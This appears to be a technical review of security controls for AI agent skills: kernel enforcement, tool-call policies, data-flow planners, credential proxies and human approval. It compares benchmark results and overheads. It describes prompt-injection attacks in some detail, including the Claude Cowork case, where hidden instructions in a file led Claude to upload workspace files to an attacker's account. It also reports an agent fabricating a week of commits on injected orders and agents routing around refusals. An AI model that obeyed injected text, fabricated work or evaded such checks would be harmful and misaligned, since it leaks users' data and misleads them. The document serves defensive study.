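ActPlane was also tested on 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks from OpenAgentSafety, a safety benchmark. The tasks lead the agent towards something unsafe, such as sending out credentials or wiping system settings. Before each task, a model wrote rules based on its description. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of these (74%), and most of the other 28 involved effects that its kernel hooks don't cover. It also triggered on 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it, or about 40 tasks.

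The model that wrote these rules had an advantage because most of the descriptions named a target for a rule, such as a file or command. An instruction hidden in a web page wouldn't appear in the description, so the 74% result may not apply to prompt injection.

The choice of test cases can also make a score look better than it is. Sistla and colleagues report that Tether blocked all 344 attacks they scored. Like Tether's false-alarm rates, this result covers only runs that Tether could trace fully. It also excludes attacks that only put malicious content in a permitted file. The researchers refined their policy by running drafts of it on benchmark traces, so anyone starting a new project should expect worse results.

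Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 were unrequested edits to protected files, which many users would want stopped. Another 17 came from reading secret files, typically through commands such as `grep -r`, which opens every file in a folder. Tests of a skill that searches folders should therefore include a forbidden file in one of them, to check whether the skill can handle being refused access.

### What the agent does after a refusal

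Zheng and colleagues measured how much ActPlane's explanations help by removing them. Detection hardly changed, at 75.4% of violations without explanations and 77.2% with them. But the agent then complied in only 31.4% of the detected cases without an explanation, compared with 97.7% with one.

This comparison may exaggerate the benefit of explaining a refusal. Many ActPlane rules only send the agent a message and don't refuse anything. In the 607 policies that Zheng and colleagues translated, 66% of the clauses were of this kind. Without its message, such a rule has no effect, which could also explain why the version without explanations disturbed only one compliant trace. The researchers don't report results separately for rules that block and rules that notify.

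Other studies found smaller effects. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a system for checking tool calls, reports that explanations raised recoveries from 34 to 48, or from 5.5% to 9.1% of denied actions. The study counted a recovery only when the agent met the missing requirement and made the call again, and some requirements couldn't be met. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, so the agents wasted less effort on calls that would fail again.

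*MetaPermit* (2026), which presents another access-control system, describes a test of a single model on 70 attack cases. The agent still completed the user's task in 50.0% of cases when a refusal came with a structured explanation, compared with 34.9% when the system refused silently. An explanation seems worth adding, but a developer shouldn't expect it to make 97.7% of agents comply. *From Denial to Detour* (2026) found that the wording of a refusal also affects whether agents look for another route, so the host has to block every forbidden route itself.

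Enforcing good rules can sometimes help an agent finish its work. Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on the 21 coding tasks in a 217-task benchmark that had requirements it could enforce. Compared with no enforcement, scores rose by 9.9 points for carrying out the user's request, 9.7 for implementation and testing, and only 2.8 for compliance with the written rules. A language model did the scoring here too.

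### Argus on live agents

Kashyap and colleagues built a benchmark called ORBIT to test whether killing only the offending process, as Argus does, stops attacks and still lets the agent finish its task. ORBIT has 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless tasks, and its agents run real shell commands. Most of the attacks hide instructions in web pages, search results, error logs or other material the agent reads for its task.

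ORBIT checks for a distinctive sign that each successful attack leaves, such as a particular file or network event. It ignores Argus's alerts, so an attack that Argus detected too late still counts as a success. The researchers ran every scenario five times for each model and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once.

| Model running the agent | Successful attacks without Argus, of 111 | Successful attacks with Argus, of 111 | False alarms, of 43 harmless tasks | User's task completed, without and with Argus |
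|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 108 | 49 | 0 | 98.4%, 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 | 31 | 2 | 100.0%, 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 96.8%, 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 63 | 41 | 12 | 98.4%, 97.6% |

The attack counts in the table come from the paper's results for each type of attack and exclude 15 scenarios in which the attacker tries to shut Argus down. Kashyap and colleagues also exclude these scenarios from most of their totals, but they include them in the 38.9% success rate they report for GPT-5.1 with Argus. On the same 111 scenarios as the others, that rate is 44.1%, and the average reduction across the four models is about 27 percentage points instead of the 28.6 they report.

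Argus cut the number of successful attacks by half on Claude Sonnet 4.6, by slightly more on GPT-5.1, and by only about a third on GLM-5.2. The perfect result for Claude Opus 4.7 is mostly due to the model, since 102 of the 111 attacks failed even without Argus.

Argus's effectiveness depended heavily on the type of attack. It did well when the injected instruction made the agent run a command or disclose credentials. When the instruction arrived in a file, a web page or search results, 53% to 80% of attacks still succeeded on the three models other than Opus. The file reads and web requests in those attacks look much like the agent's normal work.

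Six attack scenarios were designed around Argus's authorisation rules. Across the four models, they succeeded in 11 of 24 cases without Argus and 9 of 24 with it. The sample is small, but it gives little reason to expect strong protection against an attacker who knows the rules. All 60 attempts to disable Argus failed, although it detected only 50 of them.

Argus had little effect on task completion. Even with GLM-5.2, where it raised a false alarm on 12 of the 43 harmless tasks, completion fell by less than one percentage point. Kashyap and colleagues also tested CaMeL, which restricts an agent's plan and tool calls before they run. With GPT-5.1, 54.8% of attacks failed under CaMeL and 61.1% under Argus. The agent completed 77.0% of its tasks under CaMeL, compared with 98.2% under Argus.

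### A manifest enforced without kernel checks

SkillGuard is a useful comparison because it enforces a skill's manifest entirely in the harness. Pan and colleagues tested it on 50 skills with three agents, using two malicious versions of each skill, one with an instruction that blended into the text and one with an obvious instruction. SkillGuard reduced successful attacks from 53 to 31 out of 150 (35.3% to 20.7%) for the blended instructions, and from 55 to 27 out of 150 (36.7% to 18.0%) for the obvious ones. The researchers automatically approved every request for a permission that the manifest declared, though an attentive user might have refused some of them.

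The agents completed 87.1% of legitimate tasks without SkillGuard and 80.6% with it. Codex accounted for the whole loss, falling from 97.6% to 78.0%, while Claude Code and Gemini CLI completed as many tasks as before. An average across agents can therefore hide a serious problem with one of them.

SkillGuard increased the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes and providers charge for) by 24.7% on average. Its effect on running time depended on how each agent reacted to a refusal. Codex tended to make a new plan, and its average run increased from 190 to 365 seconds. Gemini CLI retried, and its average increased from 258 to 343 seconds. Claude Code usually stopped early, so its average fell from 338 to 193 seconds.

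In one test, the user asked for a summary of recent commits in a folder that had no Git repository. Without SkillGuard, the agent obeyed an injected instruction to create one, invented a week of commits and summarised them, which took almost 20 minutes. With SkillGuard, it reported after 80 seconds that the task was impossible.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent isn't very capable. Without SkillGuard, Claude Code carried out only five of its 100 attacks, but it also completed only 70.7% of its legitimate tasks. Pan and colleagues think some attacks failed because the agent couldn't finish the steps. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether each attack and task had succeeded.

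Kernel checks would probably stop some of the remaining attacks, for example when the harness misjudges what a script will do. They wouldn't stop an attack that uses only the permissions in the manifest. Pan and colleagues didn't test the two together, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

### Why one system has two very different overheads

Zheng and colleagues measured an overhead of 1.9% for ActPlane when they replayed an agent's work with 32 rules loaded. Compiling the Linux kernel took 6.5% longer with 32 rules, and with 100 rules the overhead stayed below 8.4%. Cui and colleagues measured between 33% and 179% for the same system. Both sets of figures can be right, because overhead depends on how much other work the program does:

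overhead = (number of operations × added time per operation) ÷ normal running time

Cui and colleagues' benchmark opens, reads and closes files as fast as it can and does almost nothing else. On a physical machine, one version took 810 milliseconds without enforcement and 1,916 with ActPlane. If that version went through a million files, as their similar tests did, ActPlane added about 1.1 microseconds per file. Zheng and colleagues found that a single rule added 0.66 microseconds to opening a file. The two results are reasonably close, given that the machines differed and the first figure also covers reading and closing the file.

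The table gives Zheng and colleagues' median time for each operation, in microseconds.

| Operation | Without ActPlane | 1 rule | 32 rules | 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a process | 48.94 | 52.06 | 74.05 | 69.33 |
| Start a program | 248.30 | 263.95 | 314.86 | 317.03 |
| Open a file | 0.58 | 1.24 | 6.92 | 13.40 |
| Write to a file | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Connect to a server | 0.58 | 0.61 | 1.98 | 3.17 |

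Suppose a skill opens 100,000 files with 32 rules loaded. Each open takes 6.92 microseconds instead of 0.58, an increase of 6.34:

100,000 × 6.34 microseconds ≈ 0.63 seconds

The user would wait an extra 0.63 seconds whether the skill normally runs for one minute or only opens the files. The overhead would be about 1% in the first case and almost 1,100% in the second, where the running time would go from 0.058 to 0.692 seconds.

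Percentage overhead also depends on the type of machine. In Cui and colleagues' first test of ActPlane, the overhead was 33% in a virtual machine and 137% on the physical machine, even though ActPlane added 4.9 seconds in the virtual machine and only 1.1 seconds on the physical one. The percentage was lower in the virtual machine because everything else ran much more slowly there.

On these file tests, ContractWarden added less overhead than ActPlane: 12% to 13% in the virtual machine and 36% to 62% on the physical one. In separate tests, just loading ContractWarden also slowed file operations by programs unrelated to an agent, by 8% to 14%, or about a tenth of a microsecond per operation. Few people would notice this on a laptop, but it might matter on a busy file server.

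All of ActPlane's timings come from runs in which no rule fired. A refusal usually adds much more time, because the agent needs another model turn, which Zheng and colleagues put at 2 to 10 seconds. A five-second turn adds as much time as enforcement with 32 rules adds to nearly 800,000 file opens, so reducing mistaken refusals will often save more time than making the kernel code faster.

Kashyap and colleagues report only how long it takes to attach Argus to an agent, which averaged 21.2 milliseconds. They call the remaining overhead negligible but give no measurements of it. Argus can hold an operation until a language model returns a verdict, so some operations may take seconds.

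Even a quick decision outside the kernel adds a measurable delay. *Sandlock* (2026) presents a sandbox that combines Landlock and seccomp and needs no administrator rights. When its supervisor, an ordinary program, handled each network message, the median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. This increase is still insignificant compared with the time a language model request takes. Sandlock also added about 5 milliseconds to program startup time.

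### Why the scores can't be ranked

| System | Reported result | What it measures | How outcomes are decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContractWarden | 100% | Fixed checks on declared files and supported channels | Return values and side effects |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | Correct outcomes on a mixture of violations and harmless work | A language model |
| Argus | 74.1% on average | Attacks that failed, including those the model itself ignored | Signs left by the attack |
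| SkillGuard | 79.3% and 82.0% | Attacks by malicious skills that failed, including those the model ignored | A language model |

A different test could change some of these results even if the enforcement stayed the same. If ActPlane's test had included more harmless traces and left out traces close to the limit of a rule, its score would probably have risen. Argus's average would rise if the researchers replaced GPT-5.1 with a model that resists more attacks. ContractWarden's checks don't involve a model, and they assume that a person has already chosen the right files to protect.

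A proper ranking of the systems would need tests that use the same agents, tasks, rules and hardware, preferably run by an independent team. Cui and colleagues come closest by comparing two systems on file operations, but they built one of them.

### An acceptance test for the invoice skill

Anyone about to deploy a manifest can learn more from testing it on their own machine than from any of these scores. *Sandlock* offers a good model for these tests. Its ten checks include pairs in which the same kind of operation succeeds inside the permitted area and fails outside it. The researchers also ran ordinary tools, including Python, make and pytest, which worked once given access to their temporary folders.

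Testing invoice-upload requires a separate user account with sample invoices and a fake SSH key, a test account at the accounting service, and a second web server that the tester controls. A test copy of the skill should keep the same rules but replace upload.py with a script that attempts each operation below.

| Operation | Expected result | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Succeeds | The contents are correct |
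| Read an invoice added after the skill started | Succeeds | The contents are correct |
| Load a Python library | Succeeds | Python has not saved a compiled copy |
| Send an invoice to the accounting service | Succeeds | The invoice is in the test account |
| Read the fake SSH key | Refused | The script received no data |
| Open the key through a symbolic link in the invoice folder | Refused | The script received no data |
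| Create a file in the invoice folder | Refused | There is no new file, even an empty one |
| Start a program other than Python | Refused | The program has left no output |
| Connect to the second server | Refused | The server's log is empty |
| Send the second server a message without connecting first | Refused | No message has arrived |
| Read the key from a child process after the main script exits | Refused | The child received no data |
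| Start the skill while the loader's background service is off | The skill doesn't start | The script has left no output |
| Read the key from a program outside the skill | Succeeds | The user's other software still works |

The tester should repeat the refusal tests several hundred times, with other programs running, to have a reasonable chance of finding timing-dependent faults. By the 3/n rule, 300 runs without a failure would rule out a failure rate above about 1%.

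Next, the agent should use the real skill, still with the test account, on a normal month and on rarer cases such as an empty folder or a damaged invoice. The tester should record how often the agent finishes, how long it takes and every refusal. The tester can also ask for only one month's invoices when the folder contains several months' worth, to find out whether the agent uploads them all.

These tests need repeating after updates to the skill, the kernel or Python. A Python update can replace the program file with one that has a new inode, and the old rules would then stop the skill from starting. If an operation fails when it should succeed, the remedy is to add the narrowest permission that fixes it and rerun all the tests that expect a refusal, in case the new permission allows one of those operations.

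## What to leave to policy above the kernel

Suppose a skill called sales-report may read one database, `sales.db`, and upload reports to a file-sharing service. On Monday, the user asks for last month's totals, and the skill's script uploads them. On Tuesday, an injected instruction makes the same script upload a customer list. Both times, the kernel receives the same requests:

1. Open `sales.db` for reading.
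2. Read data from it.
3. Connect to the file-sharing service on port 443.
4. Send encrypted data.

Size doesn't reliably distinguish a report from a customer list, because a long report can be larger than a short list. The kernel can observe an operation but not what it means to the user, a problem security researchers call the semantic gap. Organising the data differently sometimes helps. If the customer names were in a separate file, the manifest could leave that file out. But the script could still upload the totals to a stranger's account on the same service, because the account's name is inside the encrypted request.

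Anthropic describes a case of this in Claude Cowork. The product has to contact api.anthropic.com, so its network proxy allowed that domain. An outside party reported that a malicious file in the user's workspace could carry hidden instructions along with an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and used the key to upload them to the attacker's own Anthropic account. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on its list of allowed domains. Anthropic now regards an allowed domain as permission to use every function available there.

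### How much of a policy fits in a kernel rule

The ActPlane study gives some idea of how common this problem is. Zheng and colleagues sorted the 1,361 policies in the instruction files of 64 software projects by what a program would have to check.

| What the policy depends on | Share | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning or style only | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
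| The contents of a file | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| A single system event | 29% | "Never push to main directly." |
| Several system events | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

ActPlane's rules cover only the last two groups, which contain 607 policies, or 45% of the total. The kernel handles the bytes a program writes to a file, but checking whether they follow a coding convention requires a parser for that programming language. For coding-convention policies, Zheng and colleagues recommend linters, which check source code for errors and style.

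Many policies also leave out details that a rule would need. Of the 1,127 that concerned file contents or system events, only 26.4% named every command, path or pattern. Another 64.2% required knowledge of the project, such as which folder holds the "upstream source code". The remaining 9.4% depended on the current task, as in "Do not update dependencies without approval". The kernel can detect a package manager starting, but it has no record of whether the user approved the update.

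Most of the policies that named every detail a rule would need were about file contents. The paper's percentages imply that only about 80 of the 607 policies in ActPlane's range could become kernel rules without anyone looking up further details.

These instructions are for coding agents in popular repositories. Language models did most of the sorting, and people checked a sample of 100 statements. Skills for invoices or email may have a different mix, probably with fewer rules about code style and more about who may receive what, which the kernel is also poorly suited to check.

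### Harm that kernel rules don't stop

ActPlane failed to stop 28 of the unsafe tasks in its OpenAgentSafety test. Zheng and colleagues divide these into three groups, without saying how many were in each. In the first, the harm was in a message. In the second, the agent wrote harmful content to a file it was allowed to write. In the third, the effect happened inside a service, such as a change to a database, where ActPlane's hooks didn't reach. The researchers consider the first two outside ActPlane's purpose and say that stopping the third would require hooks that can interpret the service's protocol.

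Skills add three more gaps. A tool can run on someone else's machine, which the user's kernel can't control. A script can misuse a credential it legitimately has, for example by deleting old invoices with the token it needs for uploading new ones. And a skill's text can contain bad advice for the model, such as to always recommend one supplier, without causing any forbidden operation.

| Gap | Main control |
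|---|---|
| Harmful message | Content review before sending |
| Harmful file content | Linters or content review |
| Effect inside a remote service | Tool-call policy and limits at the service |
| Action by a tool on another machine | Tool-call policy and limits at the service |
| Misuse of a permitted credential | A proxy that holds the credential |
| Bad advice in the model's context | Review of the skill, with data-flow control to limit the results |

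Human approval can support any of these controls when an action is hard to undo. None of them replaces the kernel checks on files, programs and addresses.

### Granting effects instead of access

Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, propose writing permissions in terms of consequences. An ordinary permission names an interface, such as the upload function. Their model instead grants effects, where an effect is an action on a resource, with recipients and an amount if these apply. For Monday's task, the grant could be:

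read(`sales.db`)
disclose(monthly totals → head office)

Every call to a service has an effect contract, a signed list of everything the call could cause, including effects on third parties. A checkpoint allows the call only if

effects in the contract ⊆ effects in the grant.

The checkpoint lets the agent send the totals to head office but not the customer list, because the grant doesn't include that disclosure. In Wei and Xiong's example, a user allows an agent to send a summary to Alice, and a document the agent reads says to copy Bob as well. The call to send it to Bob has a different contract, so the checkpoint refuses it even if the document fooled the model. If the user had approved both recipients, the document could still influence which of them the agent chose.

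Wei and Xiong prove that no effect outside the grant can occur if each contract lists every possible effect and every effect passes a checkpoint. Both conditions are hard to meet. For services whose code isn't public, people would have to assemble the contracts from documentation and observed behaviour, and a missing entry would silently break the guarantee. Wei and Xiong compared 55 recent systems with their model and found none that covered all of it, but they haven't measured a working deployment.

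The idea still helps divide the work, because checking each effect requires different information. The kernel can check that a script reads only `sales.db`. Checking the recipient requires access to the upload request before encryption, and checking that the data is the monthly totals requires a record of where it came from.

### Checking a tool call's arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) enforces rules about the names and arguments of tool calls. If sales-report used a tool called `upload_file`, a rule could allow the call only when the `folder` argument is "head-office". Progent applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that matches no rule. By default, the agent gets an explanation when a call is blocked and can try something else.

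A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and can propose changes as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the agent is only allowed to search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes permission to read mail and post to Slack. One of those messages contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider.

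Progent has to accept the first change without letting the injected message cause another. It uses a solver, a program that decides whether a logical statement always holds, to compare the old policy P with the proposed policy P′:

calls allowed by P′ ⊆ calls allowed by P

A new policy that is no broader than the old one takes effect automatically. Any other policy takes effect only if a person approves it or a setting chosen in advance allows it. An injected message can therefore cause the model to write bad rules, but those rules can't add a permission unless the person or the setting allows it.

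Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection in office, banking and travel tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. In these tests, the approver accepted every proposed expansion. The results therefore come from the rules the model chose and don't show how much protection the solver's check would add. Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so asking a person to approve each one might be practical.

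Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need no extra permission, such as persuading an agent to prefer one seller's product. Tuesday's upload could also pass without extra permission if the script put the customer list in `report.csv` and sent it to the right folder. They also reason that all of an agent's external effects go through tool calls. This reasoning works well for `upload_file`, whose arguments describe what it does, but badly for `bash release.sh`, whose only argument is a script's name.

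### Tracking data in the planner

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits outgoing email still lets an injected prompt send sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, addresses this by recording where each value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python.
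2. An interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. If the plan needs a fact from an untrusted document, a quarantined model extracts it. This second model has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the fact with a record of its sources and of who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function checks these records and allows or refuses the call.

An injected instruction in an email can change a value, such as a recipient's address, but it can't add a step to the plan. The policy function can then refuse the address because it came from an untrusted email.

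CaMeL makes each check just before a tool call, so it may detect a missing approval only after a lot of work. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan first. It turns the plan into a finite set of states and searches every path for one that breaks a rule, such as a path that cuts a computer off from the network before the incident team has approved. It gives any such path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan. CaMeLoT treats every loop as if it could run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

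Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a planner from Microsoft that puts two labels on every message and tool result. The integrity label shows whether untrusted data may have influenced it, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. FIDES can enforce two basic policies:

- A tool call with important consequences must come from a trusted context.
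- A call that sends data must satisfy: people who can read the channel ⊆ people who may read the data.

When FIDES combines two pieces of data, only people allowed to read both may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Reading one untrusted web page would normally make the planner's whole context untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing the page in a variable and giving the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about the page. FIDES can restrict that answer to yes or no, which limits the page's influence to one bit. A policy may allow such an answer where it would block free text.

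FIDES could distinguish the two uploads in the sales example. A database tool could label the customer names as readable only by the sales team and the totals as readable by head office too. The second policy would then allow the totals to go to head office and block the names. But if the skill's script reads the database and uploads the result in one shell command, the planner never handles the separate fields and has no labels to compare.

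With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo. Under the same enforcement, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1, both older OpenAI models. Costa and colleagues don't claim to stop every leak, since an observer might learn something from the order or timing of the agent's tool calls.

The assumptions behind these systems also don't all hold for skills. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses the same threat model as CaMeL and FIDES, which treats the user, the planning model and the tools' code as trusted. A skill, however, may include a script from a stranger, which shouldn't be trusted. The planner also has to read SKILL.md. If the harness labels that file as trusted, a malicious author can direct the plan, but if it labels the file as untrusted, the first FIDES policy blocks every important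 action after the planner has read it. Kernel limits can contain the script, but someone still has to review the instructions in SKILL.md.

### Keeping credentials away from the skill

In the invoice manifest, the harness gives the upload script an access token, and the kernel can't control how the script uses it. A credential proxy removes the need to hand over the token:

1. The script sends its request to the proxy without a token.
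2. The proxy identifies the skill and checks the operation. For invoice-upload, it allows creating an invoice but not deleting one.
3. The proxy adds the token and sends the request to the accounting service.
4. It returns the service's reply to the script.

If a proxy adds the access token to a skill's requests, the skill's script never has the token and can't leak it. The kernel can block connections that bypass the proxy. However, the proxy must be able to read each request, which makes it part of the trusted computing base. It also can't verify that an allowed request contains the right data, such as the correct invoice.

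After the Cowork incident, Anthropic added a proxy that passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry that session's token. A request with an attacker's key now fails, even though it goes to the same domain. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork request from one sent by any other program. The user's main credentials stay outside the virtual machine, and the session token has fewer permissions and can be revoked separately.

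A proxy can also be a weak point. Anthropic reports that the standard components in its products, including gVisor and seccomp, proved dependable, but the proxy it built itself failed. Wei and Xiong propose limiting the damage from a stolen credential by making each credential valid for a single call and attaching the conditions of the grant to it.

### Limits at the remote service

The service that carries out an action can enforce limits that nobody on the user's machine can bypass. An accounting service could issue a token that can only be used to create invoices for one company, up to a fixed number per day. A local proxy can apply similar rules, but they won't help if someone steals the token and uses it elsewhere.

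*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) describes the practice of giving a calendar tool administrator access to a company's whole Google Workspace. An attacker who injects an instruction could then use the tool's credentials to reach email and files. A token limited to calendars would prevent this without any analysis of the model's behaviour.

Spending limits need a shared record. If a user wants one flight and two sub-agents each have permission to buy one, they can buy two. Wei and Xiong's solution is to reserve the money or quantity before each purchase, so that

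amount reserved + amount spent ≤ budget.

The check and the reservation must happen as a single step, or both sub-agents could pass the check at the same moment. Each purchase also needs an identifier that stays the same if the agent retries after a lost reply, so that the service doesn't charge twice. An attacker could still split a large purchase into many tasks with separate budgets, so the user also needs an overall limit.

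Remote tools depend heavily on controls above the kernel, and many servers lack them. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 reachable Model Context Protocol servers, about 41% of which offered tools without any authentication. A remote tool can also change after the user has approved it. Anthropic recommends trying unreviewed tools with fake data first.

### What to ask a person

Human approval suits decisions that depend on what the user wants, but approval fatigue limits how often a system can request it. Wei and Xiong would therefore base approval on whether an action can be undone. A standing grant could cover reading and reversible changes, while payments, disclosures and physical actions would need fresh approval.

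For sales-report, this would mean a prompt for every upload, since nobody can take back a disclosure. A more practical rule might be to ask only when the recipient or the type of data is new. The prompt should state the consequence, such as "send 2,300 customer records to an account outside the company", because "allow upload_file?" gives the user very little information to base a decision on.

The component that carries out the action should write the approval prompt from the actual request. Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval prompts or made them describe something other than what the agent did. Even an accurate prompt fails if an attacker has already persuaded the user, as in Anthropic's exercise with the pasted instructions.

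Another model can take over some approvals. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to decide whether a command should run. The classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox, which limits what the missed actions can do.

### Reviewing messages, files and advice

Someone or something has to read a message or file to tell whether it is harmful. A harness can hold an outgoing email while a classifier checks it, or run a linter before accepting a code change. These checks work best on content that the harness itself sends or saves. If a script writes and sends the message, a proxy has to read it instead.

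Incoming text needs checking as well. Anthropic's products can inspect a tool's result before it enters the model's context, and a small, fast model can do the inspection. Anthropic prefers checking at this point to reviewing logs later, because once injected text has steered the agent into leaking data, the log records only a successful, authorised request. Such defences still fail sometimes. On one benchmark of prompt injection, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5% to 6% of cases when they could adapt over 100 attempts.

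Bad advice is the hardest gap to close. If SKILL.md contains an instruction to recommend a particular supplier, the recommendation may look reasonable. A reviewer can look for such instructions before installation, and the user can compare the advice with another source. Pirch and colleagues suggest running each skill in a fresh context and marking where each piece of text came from. None of the four agents they examined deliberately separated tools in this way, so one tool's output could influence later calls to others. Separation would keep the supplier advice out of unrelated tasks, but not out of the skill's own task.

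### Whether the kernel should be only a backstop

Errico's AARM is a specification for systems that check an agent's actions before they take effect. It sorts actions into four classes:

- **Forbidden:** the system always refuses them, as with deleting a production database.
- **Refused in context:** an agent may normally email a partner, but not with customer records it has just read.
- **Allowed in context:** an agent may not normally delete records, but it may if the user asked it to clear out test data.
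- **Deferred:** the system lacks the information to decide, for example when an agent changes a credential outside the usual maintenance window.

According to Errico, a kernel check can fully handle only the first class, because the others depend on the user's request and the agent's earlier actions. A product that relies on kernel enforcement alone therefore can't comply with AARM. The specification recommends using the kernel as a backstop behind a control with more context.

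| Where the check runs | Resistance to bypass | Available context |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway between the agent and its tools | High | Limited |
| Code inside the agent | Medium | Full |
| The kernel, with eBPF | Very high | None |
| The vendor's own hosted agent | Depends on the vendor | Depends on the vendor |

Errico's ratings are judgements with no experiments behind them, and "none" is too pessimistic. Errico says the kernel can't determine whether an agent is sending data out after reading sensitive files unless it gets information from the application. ContractWarden's labels let the kernel determine this for the files in its contract. But the kernel can't determine from a label that the user asked for totals and not names, so Errico is right about the sales example.

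AARM proposes measuring how far an action has drifted from the request by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. This method might also miss the difference between "upload the sales report" and "upload the customer list", because the two are fairly close in meaning. A threshold strict enough to separate them might stop many legitimate actions.

Zheng and colleagues argue against relying on controls above the kernel, and the tool-call checks in their tests missed nearly all the hidden violations. Errico's list of limitations supports this, since a gateway doesn't cover shell commands, local files or direct web requests, and code inside the agent misses any tool that a developer forgot to connect to it.

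The ActPlane experiment is better evidence than AARM's ratings, but it covers less. The researchers chose all 38 rules from the 607 policies that kernel hooks can enforce, so the results don't apply to the other 754 in the study. They also designed two-thirds of the violations to use indirect paths. The test shows that tool-call checks fail on such paths, but it doesn't measure how often agents take them in ordinary work.

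For skills with scripts, the kernel should be the main control on files, programs and network addresses, because most of what a script does never appears in a tool call. AARM's argument for treating the kernel as a backstop is stronger for decisions that depend on the recipient, the meaning of the data or the user's intentions.

### Dividing up a skill's policy

Each line of a policy should go to the lowest layer that has enough information to decide it, because lower layers are harder to bypass. When the decision belongs to a higher layer, the kernel can often stop the skill from bypassing that layer, for example by blocking every network route except the proxy. The table applies this rule to a typical policy for sales-report.

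| Line in the policy | Layer that should decide | What the kernel contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Read only the sales database | Kernel | The decision |
| Change no local files | Kernel | The decision |
| Start no program except Python | Kernel | The decision |
| Contact only the file-sharing service | Proxy, which checks the host name | Blocks all other routes |
| Keep the access token secret | Credential proxy | Blocks access to the file where the token is stored |
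| Upload only to head office's folder | Credential proxy, or tool-call policy if the agent uploads through a tool | Blocks direct connections |
| Send totals but no customer names | Data-flow control in the planner | Can block the names if they are in a separate file |
| Upload only when the user asks | Tool-call policy based on the request | Can block the network for tasks that don't need it |
| Run the validation program before uploading | Kernel | Records whether the program succeeded |
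| Get the manager's approval before uploading | Plan check and human approval | Blocks uploads that bypass the approval step |
| Upload no more than one report a day | File-sharing service | Nothing |
| Ask before sharing with a new recipient | Human approval, requested by the proxy | Blocks direct connections |
| Use the company's report format | A format checker | Nothing |
| Explain the figures accurately | Content review and the user | Nothing |
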